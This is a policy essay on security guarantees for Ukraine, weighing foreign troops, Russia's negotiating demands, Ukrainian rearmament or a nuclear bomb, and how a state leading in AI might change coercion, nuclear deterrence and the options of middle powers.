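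A guarantee can deter without being certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia would gain 30 by conquering Ukraine while outsiders stood aside, and lose 70 in a war with the guarantors. If *p* is the chance that they fight, an invasion is worth

(1 − p) × 30 − p × 70 = 30 − 100p

to Russia, which is negative once *p* exceeds 30 percent. A Russian leader who thinks there is an even chance of American intervention should stay at home. The trouble is that American officials have spent years explaining why they would not fight Russia for Ukraine, and a signature alone may not bring *p* up to 30 percent in the Kremlin's estimate.

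### European troops in Ukraine

Stationing troops on the ground is one way to make a guarantee more credible. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin was too small to hold the city. Schelling bluntly described its purpose as being able to die there, because no American president could have ignored those deaths.

In September 2025 Macron announced that 26 countries had promised to contribute to a force for Ukraine after a ceasefire, some of them from outside Ukraine. Britain, France and Ukraine signed a declaration of intent in Paris on 6 January 2026. By November the preparations had included an exercise in Poland with about 2,800 soldiers from 11 countries, 1,100 of them French, according to the Ukrainian news aggregator h.ua. The site describes a plan with three parts: support for Ukraine's own army as the first line of defence, a multinational force on land, at sea and in the air, and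 legal and political commitments by the contributing states.

Most public estimates of the force's size are between 10,000 and 30,000 soldiers. Along a front of 1,200 kilometres, 20,000 would come to about 17 per kilometre, too few to stop an invasion, so they would probably be stationed well to the rear. Keeping 20,000 there permanently would tie up around 60,000, nearly as many as Britain's whole regular army, because for every soldier deployed, another is training to go and another is recovering.

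Whether such a force deters Russia depends on what the contributing governments would do after losing soldiers. Berlin's garrison had the American nuclear arsenal behind it. A European force might have only American intelligence and transport, plus a promise of help that Washington has kept vague. Russia might be tempted to test the force with a strike that killed a few dozen people, then wait for the contributing countries to quarrel. But Putin would have to be less cautious than he has been so far. Throughout the war he has avoided openly attacking NATO forces, even while NATO countries supplied weapons that killed his soldiers.

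The timing is a worse problem, because the troops would arrive only after the fighting stops, and Russia has to agree to stop. Russia says it would treat any European troops in Ukraine as legitimate targets. As long as it means this, the plan gives it a reason to keep fighting, which also keeps the force out. Ukraine's backers have not found a solution. Sending troops before a ceasefire would remove Russia's veto, but it would also bring about the direct clash with Russia that they have tried to avoid since 2022.

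### What Russia asked for in Abu Dhabi

The Americans opened the talks of 10 and 11 November by calling for a "new" security framework in Europe, and many Europeans feared a deal with Moscow made without them, according to Al-Monitor's *US calls for new Europe security at Russia-Ukraine talks* (2026). Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Russian negotiators blamed the invasion on Biden's failure to answer Putin's demands of 2021. Washington had in fact answered them in writing a month before the invasion. Kushner and his colleague Steve Witkoff asked Russia for a new proposal that would include "symmetrical steps" of its own to reassure Europe.

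The paper that Russia circulated contained little of that kind. The New York Times obtained a copy dated 10 November, which i24NEWS's *Russia demands NATO pullback to 1997 positions in Ukraine talks* (2026) summarises. In it, Russia revived its main demands of December 2021, including the withdrawal of NATO's troops to their 1997 positions, and called on the West to stop supplying Ukraine with arms. Ukraine could join the European Union only if it stayed out of the common defence policy.

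Russia also wanted Britain and France to rule out using their nuclear weapons to defend other European countries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia demands that NATO return to its 1997 borders*, this goes further than the 2021 drafts, which dealt with American nuclear weapons in Europe. The change makes sense for Moscow because Europeans doubt American protection more than in 2021, and in July 2025 Britain and France declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. If they withdrew that declaration, no nuclear power except possibly the United States would be committed to a European force in Ukraine. Britain would also have to end its long-standing assignment of its nuclear forces to NATO's defence.

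Two people involved in the talks called the paper an opening position and said that Putin might still be flexible. Opening demands are often inflated, and a state that asks for allied troops to leave Poland may settle for much less. But Putin gave no hint of flexibility on territory. Averre reports that on 12 November he told the American envoys that the only acceptable dividing line was Russia's "state border", which Moscow says includes all four annexed regions. Averre traces this demand and the limits on Ukraine's army to a memorandum of June 2025 rather than to the pre-war drafts, so Russia's demands have grown since the invasion.

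That week a Russian diplomat, Alexey Drobinin, suggested non-aggression pacts between Russia and individual NATO countries as another route. These would be assurances like those Russia gave Ukraine in 1994, in which the possible attacker makes the promise and nobody else is obliged to act on it.

Moscow's reported position on a guarantee for Ukraine can largely be reconciled with these demands. According to Washington Post sources cited by Meduza, Putin would accept an Article 5-style promise if sanctions ended and no NATO troops were in Ukraine. In August 2025 Lavrov still wanted Russia and China among the guarantors, as in Istanbul. Dropping that demand would be a real concession, because it would remove the formal veto. But Putin would still be refusing the troops that make such a promise believable. He may be comfortable with the guarantee because he doubts that anyone would honour it,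 or because he has no plan to invade again, but Ukraine cannot safely assume that he has no such plan.

By the first days of December, the gap between Washington and Kyiv had narrowed somewhat. On 30 November, Zelensky discussed "specific options" for guarantees with General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces in Europe. Zelensky said that there were now more specifics but gave no details. Witkoff and Kushner met the British, French and German national security advisers in Washington a few days later. Meanwhile, Russian officials said that they could not negotiate with Macron or the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and cited a purported transcript of a conversation between the two. Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers* (2026) reports that the transcript was fake and that, according to sources close to the Kremlin, a contractor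 for Putin's administration had the idea of circulating it.

On 4 December the Europeans, Ukraine and NATO called post-war guarantees "essential" and asked Russia to agree on a date for talks, in the Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026). The Kremlin had no plans for another round of three-way talks that year.

### Enough weapons to need no promise

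Many Ukrainians have concluded that they should rely on themselves. Zelensky said in April 2022 that the country would become a "big Israel", and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, later spoke of a "steel porcupine". The aim is to make any invader expect such heavy losses that it doesn't matter whether other countries would fight for Ukraine.

A strong Ukrainian army has clear advantages over a guarantee. It is already there, it will certainly fight, and no foreign parliament has to vote first. It also makes guarantees work better. In the calculation above, Russia gained 30 from an unopposed conquest. If a strong Ukrainian army cut that to 10, a 12.5 percent chance of outside intervention would be enough to deter Russia, instead of 30 percent. Putin expected in 2022 that Ukrainians would hardly resist, and no Russian leader considering a third invasion is likely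 to believe that again soon.

But Russia has kept attacking a strong Ukrainian army for almost five years. Averre cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies of 1.4 million Russian casualties up to June 2026, including as many as 450,000 dead. A government that accepts such losses is hard to deter by threatening more. It may, however, be easier to deter a government from starting a war than to make it stop one, because a leader already at war may fear that stopping would look like defeat.

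Strong armed forces would be very expensive for Ukraine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the country's military spending in 2024 at about $65 billion, or 34 percent of its economy, excluding much of the equipment its backers gave it. In December 2025 European leaders endorsed a peacetime Ukrainian army of 800,000. Assuming $25,000 a year for each soldier's pay and upkeep, that army would cost $20 billion a year, about a tenth of Ukraine's 2024 output, before any spending on weapons or ammunition. The European Union has agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. Relying on such loans would still leave Ukraine's defense dependent on foreign politics, though less directly than relying on foreign troops would.

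Ukraine would also need men it can hardly spare, because its economy needs workers and its birth rate is low. It makes its own drones and long-range missiles but not the interceptors that stop ballistic missiles, and it has no satellites to match American ones. Conventional forces also cannot answer a nuclear strike in kind.

Russia's peace terms are aimed at Ukraine's armed forces more than at any other remedy. If Ukraine had to limit its army and stop receiving Western arms, it would be relying on a promise again. Kyiv might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee to avoid such limits, since an army of 800,000 is more useful to it than a well-drafted guarantee.

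### A Ukrainian bomb

On 17 October 2024 Zelensky said in Brussels that he had told Trump Ukraine would either have nuclear weapons or have to be in an alliance, and that NATO was the only effective one he knew. Later that day he said that Ukraine was not preparing to build a bomb and had chosen NATO. In a television interview in February 2025 he asked what would protect Ukraine if NATO membership took years, and mentioned nuclear weapons among the possible answers. Keith Kellogg, then Trump's envoy, put the chance of Ukraine getting them back at "between slim and none".

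These remarks, like the claims of ownership in 1993, look more like bargaining than signs of a weapons programme. Ukraine's foreign ministry has repeatedly denied that the country has one, and no government or inspector has produced evidence that it does.

The best-known technical estimate appeared in The Times in November 2024. Oleksii Yizhak, an analyst at a Ukrainian government institute, argued in a paper that Ukraine could within months make a simple plutonium bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. He put the plutonium in the spent fuel from Ukraine's reactors at seven tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so in theory the spent fuel contains enough for hundreds.

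Extracting the plutonium from spent reactor fuel would be the hard part. Plutonium makes up only about 1 percent of spent fuel, so one bomb would require some 800 kilograms of fuel, or roughly two fuel assemblies. These are so radioactive that workers would have to dissolve them by remote control behind thick shielding, in a plant that Ukraine does not have. International inspectors count the assemblies and would probably notice two missing. Plutonium from power reactors also gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. A 1962 US test showed that such plutonium can still explode, but the United States had far more experience than Ukraine would.

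The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four and a half tonnes. Ukraine's largest cruise missile carries 1,150 kilograms, so the designers would have to make the weapon much smaller, and without a test they could not be sure that it worked. "Months" might be about right for a laboratory that already had separated plutonium, but several years seems more realistic for a weapon that would worry Moscow.

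Russia would try to stop Ukraine during the years it needed to build a bomb. Zelensky questioned the bargain of 1994 in Munich on 19 February 2022, and two days later Putin cited the danger of a Ukrainian bomb in the speech that prepared Russians for the invasion. In November 2024 he said that if Ukraine became a nuclear power, Russia would use all the means of destruction it had. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria to keep those countries from building a bomb, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants. If the chance of a crippling attack on Ukraine's programme were 15 percent a year, an invented figure, it would reach 56 percent over five years. Russia is already bombing Ukraine, so the extra danger is mainly that it would use weapons it has so far held back.

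If Ukraine tried to build a bomb during the war, it would probably also lose the foreign help that keeps its army in the field, well before the bomb offered any protection. American law requires the president to end most aid and arms sales to a non-nuclear state that explodes a nuclear device. European governments would find it hard to keep lending billions to a country that had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and foreign suppliers could stop selling fuel for the reactors that provide more than half of Ukraine's electricity.

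The case for a bomb is better in the long run. No country has ever tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state outright. Ukraine would need only a few weapons that Russia could not be sure of destroying. Its threat to use them would be more believable than a guarantor's, because a guarantor might hesitate to risk its own cities, while a Ukrainian government facing the end of the country would have less to lose. But the threat would be believable only if Ukraine's survival were at stake. It would do little to stop Russia from seizing another district, because Kyiv would be choosing between losing the district and losing everything.

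### Poland and South Korea

Two American allies that are richer than Ukraine and in less immediate danger have also debated nuclear weapons. In Poland, the prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at the most modern possibilities, including nuclear weapons. Andrzej Duda, then president, wanted the United States to station some of its nuclear weapons there. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, said in February 2026 that Poland should work towards a nuclear capability while respecting international rules. Those rules forbid Poland to build its own bomb, but NATO holds that they allow it to host American ones as long as the United States keeps control of them. In a United Surveys poll in March 2025, a little over half of Poles favoured acquiring nuclear weapons.

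Most of this debate is about whose protection Poland can count on. Tusk also welcomed Macron's offer to discuss extending French nuclear protection to other countries. This protection would be cheaper than a national programme and compatible with the treaty. Russia's demand in Abu Dhabi would rule it out and so could push Poland towards building a bomb, though Moscow may expect that Poland would not dare.

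South Korea is much closer to being able to build a bomb. It has a large nuclear industry and accurate missiles. North Korea has threatened it with nuclear attack, and in 2025 the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found that 76 percent of South Koreans supported having their own nuclear weapons, the most since it began asking in 2010.

South Korean public support for a bomb comes mostly from North Korea's weapons and doubts about Washington, rather than from Ukraine's fate. A poll for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs had already found 71 percent support in December 2021, two months before the full-scale invasion. Support is also weaker than that figure suggests. It fell below 40 percent in 2023 when the Korea Institute for National Unification asked people about possible consequences, such as sanctions or the loss of the American alliance. Among South Korean officials and experts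 surveyed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2024, 34 percent were in favour and 53 percent against.

South Korea has so far used the debate to get more from the United States. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States gave it a regular role in nuclear planning discussions, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine has tried a similar bargain with much less to offer, because it has no alliance to improve and its nuclear programme would start at a less advanced stage.

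### Does the war prove that disarmament was foolish?

Bill Clinton, who had pressed Kravchuk to sign in 1994, said in an Irish television interview in April 2023 that he felt terrible about having done so and did not believe Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept its weapons. People who agree with him can point to North Korea, which built a bomb and has not been invaded, and to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, eight years before NATO aircraft helped overthrow its leader.

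These examples are weaker than they look. Libya gave up crates of centrifuge parts and was far from having a weapon. North Korea was hard to attack long before its first test, because its artillery could reach Seoul. Kazakhstan, which like Ukraine has a long border with Russia and a large Russian minority, gave up more than a thousand Soviet strategic warheads and has not been invaded. Nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every attack either. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region. But these attackers had limited aims, unlike Russia in February 2022. A working Ukrainian arsenal might well have prevented the advance on Kyiv, even if it had not saved Crimea.

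Clinton's view assumes that Ukraine would have had working nuclear weapons in 2022, but Ukraine did not have that option in 1994. It had warheads that it could not fire and that would soon expire, and Russia might well have attacked before Ukraine could build new ones.

If Ukraine made a mistake, it was letting its army decay after the warheads had left. By 2014 only a small part of the army was ready to fight, and Ukraine had no ally to make up for this. Its patrons had twenty years to help it build a stronger army and did little. A stronger army would have been legal and far cheaper than a bomb, and it would not have given Russia the same excuse for a preventive war.

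Governments today may still agree with Clinton, whatever historians conclude about 1994. A country that can fire the weapon it is asked to give up is in a stronger position than Ukraine was, and after this war it would be reckless to trade that weapon for a promise to consult.

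## If the coercing state led in AI

Russia has an enormous nuclear arsenal but very little AI of its own. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, says it has "approximately zero ability to compete in AI". The United States leads in late 2026. Its companies have the strongest models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The gap in computing power is wider. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* put the US share of the world's GPU (the chips that train and run AI models) cluster performance at about 75 percent in May 2025, and China's at 15 percent.

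A lead of a few months in AI may not decide a war, but writers who expect AI to upset the balance of power have a larger lead in mind. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that once AI has automated the main steps of AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. This assumes that other countries cannot copy or steal the leading country's advances.

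Suppose a nuclear power with such a lead wanted land from a neighbour that had patrons but no nuclear weapons. Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about the United States and China and barely mentions countries in Ukraine's position. Unattributed parallels with Ukraine are therefore inferences from the course of the war.

### A lead that is hard to show

Russia could demonstrate its missiles, as it did when it fired an Oreshnik at Dnipro. An AI lead is much harder to demonstrate. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, contrasts it with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from that explosion on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the result. Governments have no equivalent way to detect AI advances, so they may not know when a rival has crossed an important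 threshold.

A state can also lose its advantage by demonstrating it. If it proves that it can break into a patron's air-defence network, the patron will repair or disconnect the network. Other gains might stay hidden, a possibility that Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. A state could use AI to learn far more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice, though they would see a new missile shield or an ocean full of sensors being built.

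An attacker that led in AI would often have to make claims its opponents could not check. In Ukraine, the patrons could best check Russian threats by watching the depots where Russia stores its tactical warheads. They would have much less to watch if the threat rested on an AI lead, so governments might ignore a real danger or give in to an imaginary one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race will leave states unsure who is ahead and afraid of being overtaken. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller writes that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whatever it can really do.

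AI might also change the nuclear threat itself. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments in Britain suggest that the public finds a nuclear threat more believable when launch would be automatic. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* calls it unlikely that any government will let a machine decide to launch. But Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating if an attack cuts off the country's leaders. In 2022 North Korea said it would strike automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command.

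AI that only advises commanders can confuse signals too. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites the scholar James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine careful signalling. Washington's method of sending Ukraine one type of weapon at a time and watching how Russia reacts works only if Russia's reactions follow some pattern.

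### Weapons that age before they arrive

An attacker's lead in AI would probably lower the weapon's value, V, in the formula for sending a weapon, V > Δp × C. Russia took weeks or months to move its depots out of HIMARS range and its ships out of Storm Shadow's reach. An attacker with much better AI might find the launchers sooner and work out how to jam the missiles within days.

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, political scientist James Fearon expects AI to make armies better at taking or defending territory when the opponent has no nuclear weapons. He compares this with the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia. He singles out aiming conventional weapons and breaking into an enemy's military networks as uses worth thinking about. But he suspects that the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to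 make its arms industry far more efficient.

The faster a weapon loses its value, the less time a patron has to decide whether to send it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon is worth 5 on the day the target asks for it, and that sending it raises the probability of a war by 0.3 percentage points. If the war would do 1,000 in damage, the expected loss is 3, so the patron should send the weapon. But the weapon's value falls as the attacker adapts.

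| Time in which the weapon loses half its value | How long it remains worth sending | Value left after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.8 months | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 2.2 months | 0.6 |

The United States refused to send Ukraine the Patriot, then approved it nine months later. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the weapon would no longer be worth the risk to a patron that waited that long. The patron could then conclude that it had been right to refuse, even though it would have done better to send the weapon at once.

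A patron would also learn less from giving aid gradually, which weakens Janice Gross Stein's case for small steps. If the attacker's abilities change greatly between deliveries, its reaction to one is a poor guide to how it will react to the next.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit. Small drones have had this effect in Ukraine. He also expects delays between when an AI system proposes a weapon and when an army can use it, since factories have to be built and soldiers trained. Weapons also become obsolete at different rates. An opponent can learn to jam a guided missile, but not an ordinary artillery shell or a simple mine. A patron that expected the attacker to lead in AI would do well to send such weapons in bulk before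 the war.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear patron

The patrons' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons probably helps protect the supply lines in Poland. If AI let an attacker destroy those weapons first, the supply lines would lose that protection.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in detail how this might happen. A disarming strike has to destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos before they can fire, and stop any missiles that survive. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle so far, more than physics. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make weapons ten times cheaper to develop and build for the leading country. That country could then afford a large constellation of radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.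 A country without such AI would pay more to build each new silo than the leader would pay to neutralise it.

Pimpale's own figures support a smaller saving. He cites the accounts of the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall to between a third and a half. To bring costs down to a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale expects production savings too, larger in defence than in commercial work, but part of the production cost is physical labour and materials.

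His missile defence example has a similar gap. It starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, and defence becomes a bargain when the interceptor costs $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, and a tenfold cut would only bring it down to the price of the missile.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find because water blocks radar and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Winter-Levy pointed out that nuclear submarines are quiet enough to have collided without detecting each other. A navy can also mislead searchers by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help the hiding side too, for instance by running underwater drones that imitate a submarine's behaviour. It cites the decoys that both armies have used in Ukraine to make each other waste ammunition.

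A state that missed a submarine could not easily stop that submarine's missiles with interceptors. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the world when it was launched. A French submarine carries 16 missiles, so at the same rate, stopping them all if they were launched from one place would take about 25,600 interceptors. Faster missiles would require more.

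Fearon thinks the operation is too complicated to rely on, because thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. A country that felt threatened could disconnect its nuclear command from outside networks or hide weapons inside the attacker's territory in advance. He also passes on a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol large lakes, where enemy navies cannot follow.

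The best reply to these sceptics is that AI could speed up undersea sensing far beyond what submarine planners expected. Construction of the first *Columbia*-class missile submarine, the next American generation, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, so that ten years bring as much progress as a century at the old pace. By the time the last of the twelve submarines first went to sea, sensors would be about fifty years ahead of what its planners expected it to face at retirement.

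Winter-Levy agrees that the outcome depends on whether AI advances faster than the threatened states can adapt, and that dangerous gaps could open. But many adaptations are quick and cheap, such as driving mobile launchers faster, covering roads with netting and building dummy vehicles.

On present evidence the sceptics have the better case, at least about a deliberate first strike over a country like Ukraine. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the attacker valued the target at 30 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A disarming strike would be worthwhile only if its chance of failure was below 3 percent. Even a 5 percent chance of failure would mean an expected loss of 50, more than the target was worth. Nobody has ever tried such a strike, so no general could honestly promise a 97 percent chance of success.

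Britain and France are more exposed than the United States. Neither has mobile missile launchers on land, and each can have as few as one missile submarine at sea. To threaten their deterrents, an attacker might need to find only two submarines, though France also has nuclear missiles on aircraft. Both countries are preparing to lead a force in Ukraine after a ceasefire, and they might hesitate to do so even if the coercing state's AI lead were far too small for it to disarm the United States.

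### What patrons would still fear

If second-strike forces survive, an attacker that led in AI would probably leave the patrons' territory alone, as Russia has. The patrons would still fear nuclear war, because the attacker would still have nuclear weapons. Fearon makes Schelling's point about stakes by comparing a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks. Winter-Levy applies the point to Russia, noting that the American economy is about 15 times as large, yet Washington cannot push Moscow far on anything Moscow considers vital.

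The same reasoning limits how much AI could add to an attacker's hold over the target's patrons. A patron with little at stake would stay out of a war with a nuclear-armed attacker whether or not the attacker led in AI. The lead would matter far more on the battlefield. The attacker could use its nuclear weapons to keep the patrons out of the fighting and its AI to defeat the country they were helping. The target would then be in a worse position than Ukraine, even if AI never endangered any submarines.

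If second-strike forces became less secure, an attacker would have less fear of retaliation and might take more chances, which would raise Δp, the risk that each delivery adds. In the example above, an increase from 0.3 to 0.9 percent would raise the expected loss from 3 to 9, so the patron should withhold a weapon worth 5. Pimpale expects threatened powers to rely more on launching their missiles as soon as they detect an attack. A false alarm during a dispute over arms deliveries would then be much more dangerous.

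However, a patron that expected to be the next victim would have a strong reason to stop the attacker early, so V would rise, as it probably has for some of Russia's neighbours. Fear might therefore do more to divide an alliance than to stop it from acting.

An attacker that led in AI could also take small steps of its own. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the leading state could wear an opponent down through deniable sabotage and a growing conventional military advantage, without ever doing enough to provoke a nuclear response. Its example is American pressure on China over Taiwan. In the Ukraine war, the small steps came mainly from Ukraine's patrons. An attacker with a large AI lead could use the same approach against them, for example by disrupting a railway one week and an ammunition factory the next. According to the essay, nobody can reliably predict which step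 a national leader will find intolerable.

### Could a weaker state build its own weapons?

Ukraine got around its patrons' limits by building its own drones and missiles. It already had rocket designers, aircraft factories and many software engineers, and European governments paid for much of the output. Russia also had no great advantage in AI. Few other states exposed to such coercion could count on all of these conditions.

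Cost would be a serious problem for the defender. At $55,000 each, 30,000 FP-1 drones cost about $1.65 billion. An attacker that achieved Pimpale's tenfold saving could buy the same number for $165 million. The defender would also have to update its software more often, and the attacker would try to break into its factories' networks and steal the drone designs.

A weaker state would still have some access to AI. China offers cheap models that anyone can download and run, and even the leading state's own products may be available for a while. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces (CBS News, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*). A company can close an account once it notices the misuse, while a downloaded model keeps working but will fall behind whatever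 the coercing state is using.

The safest weapons for such a state may be those that depend least on networks. Both armies in Ukraine already fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. Fearon thinks that the fear of hidden intrusions could make every army less confident in complicated operations. This discourages attack if both sides are equally vulnerable, but an attacker that could clean its own systems and disable the enemy's would have a great temporary advantage.

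### Where Russia is a poor model

Russia used nuclear threats to make up for the weakness of its army and economy. A coercing state that led in AI might be the stronger side. It might not need to mention nuclear weapons, because the target's patrons would already doubt that their help could change the result.

The West imposed sanctions on Russia, but an attacker that led in AI could threaten to cut off AI services to countries that wanted to punish it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that a smaller country will lose much of its diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate large parts of its economy. A government whose hospitals, banks and tax offices ran on the attacker's models would find it hard to vote for sanctions.

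The AI leader may instead be the target's patron, as in 2026, when the United States leads in AI and Ukraine still relies on American intelligence. The target then risks having its patron withhold something it has come to need. Washington could suspend access to AI at least as easily as it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for a brief period in March 2025.

According to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*, the Trump administration has increasingly linked access to American AI to negotiations over trade, security and diplomacy. Press TV's *OpenAI and Anthropic release new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported in June that the two companies had released new models to clients the administration had approved. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which was at war with the United States, so its account is weak evidence of how the approvals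 worked.

### The American war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States has nuclear weapons and leads the world in AI. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and its 2025 partnership treaty with Russia does not oblige Russia to fight for it. The war is therefore the closest thing so far to a test of what concessions a state that leads in AI can force from a non-nuclear one.

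AI greatly sped up the American attack on Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by American air force officer Patricia Brennan, describes how the Maven Smart System combined hundreds of intelligence sources to recommend targets. Claude helped Maven reason about the data. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 in 38 days. The commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that work that once took hours or days now took seconds.

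Iran did not give in. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Strikes on the first day had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son took over. By July, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. The war continued anyway, so a lack of targets does not explain why the United States had not won.

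Cooper says the United States met its objectives in under forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. That may be true of the military tasks he was given, but Iran can still close the strait, which is an important means of threatening others. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The outcome fits Schelling's view that compellence is hard, because the United States had to keep up the pressure while it suffered too, and it could not make Iran yield by a deadline.

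AI also made it easier to make mistakes quickly. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

Iran's resistance offers other exposed states only limited reassurance. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through Hormuz, so Iran could hurt the attacker's economy in a way that Ukraine, Moldova or Estonia could not. American voters also turned against the war, and Trump acknowledged that it had probably contributed to his party's losses in the November elections. A dictator with the same technology would have less to fear from voters. A bombing campaign also does not show how AI would help an occupying army like Russia's.

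The killing of Khamenei is the most worrying detail for a country like Ukraine. In February 2022 Zelensky stayed in Kyiv and rallied resistance while Russian columns approached. If Russia had been able to find and kill him and his ministers on the first day, Ukraine might still have fought, as Iran did. But with Russian troops on the edge of the capital, a few days of confusion could have been enough to lose the city.

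The Iran war is weaker evidence about patrons, because Iran had no coalition behind it comparable to Ukraine's, and so nobody had to decide, weapon by weapon, how much nuclear risk to accept.

### What exposed states could do in advance

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a plan for what it calls middle powers, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan assumes that the United States will probably develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and recommends that other democracies use their influence while they still have it. It is mainly about American dominance rather than an invasion like Russia's of Ukraine. The test in the last column of the table below comes from the Ukrainian case.

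| Measure | Who would have to act in a crisis | Would it survive a patron's fear of escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage over chip supply | The supplier countries | Partly, because they can stop exports without firing a shot |
| Contract for access to the best models | The patron, by keeping the service running | No, if the patron can switch it off |
| Working copies of models in the country's own data centres | The exposed state | Yes, until they are out of date |
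| Shut-off controls on the leader's data centres | Whoever holds the switch | Probably not, unless the switch works by default |
| AI built to refuse attacks on other states | Nobody | Yes, if anyone can verify it |
| Coalition of smaller powers | Its members | Only if it can act without unanimity |

AI companies need chips from Taiwan and South Korea, and chipmakers need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Forethought suggests that middle powers should be willing to sell to China instead if the United States denies them AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a handful of years, which would end this leverage. Ukraine's leverage in 1993 was also temporary, because its warheads were ageing.

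Being useful to chipmakers is also not enough to keep a country safe. Before 2022, Ukraine produced about half of the purified neon that chipmakers use in their lasers. The two main plants closed soon after the invasion, and the industry managed with stockpiles and other suppliers. Taiwan is much harder to replace, but that might also make an attacker more eager to seize it. The Dutch government would have to stop ASML's exports while a nuclear power was threatening the Netherlands. That seems easier than sending missiles, because nobody would have to shoot, but the Dutch would still have to weigh a small country's fate against their own safety.

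Forethought wants middle powers to get access to AI models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they could host secure data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a version in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access and security.

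A contract of this kind resembles the Budapest Memorandum if the supplier can break it without penalty. Where the AI runs matters more than the contract's wording. A patron that controls the service from abroad can suspend it in seconds, and a frightened government might do so to calm a crisis. If the exposed state has a working copy, the patron can withhold only later versions, much as Washington could not forbid Ukraine to use its own drones. But the leading companies would be reluctant to hand over copies, because a spy could steal them or a government could misuse them.

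**Shut-off controls.** Forethought also suggests that the allies could demand a way to destroy American data centres if Washington cut off their access. It regards this as a late-stage measure, for when governments understand what is at stake. The idea resembles a small deterrent force and has the problem Schelling identified in deliberate threats. A state without nuclear weapons would have to do enormous damage to a nuclear power and then wait for the response. A patron holding the switch on its behalf would probably hesitate even more than it did over missiles.

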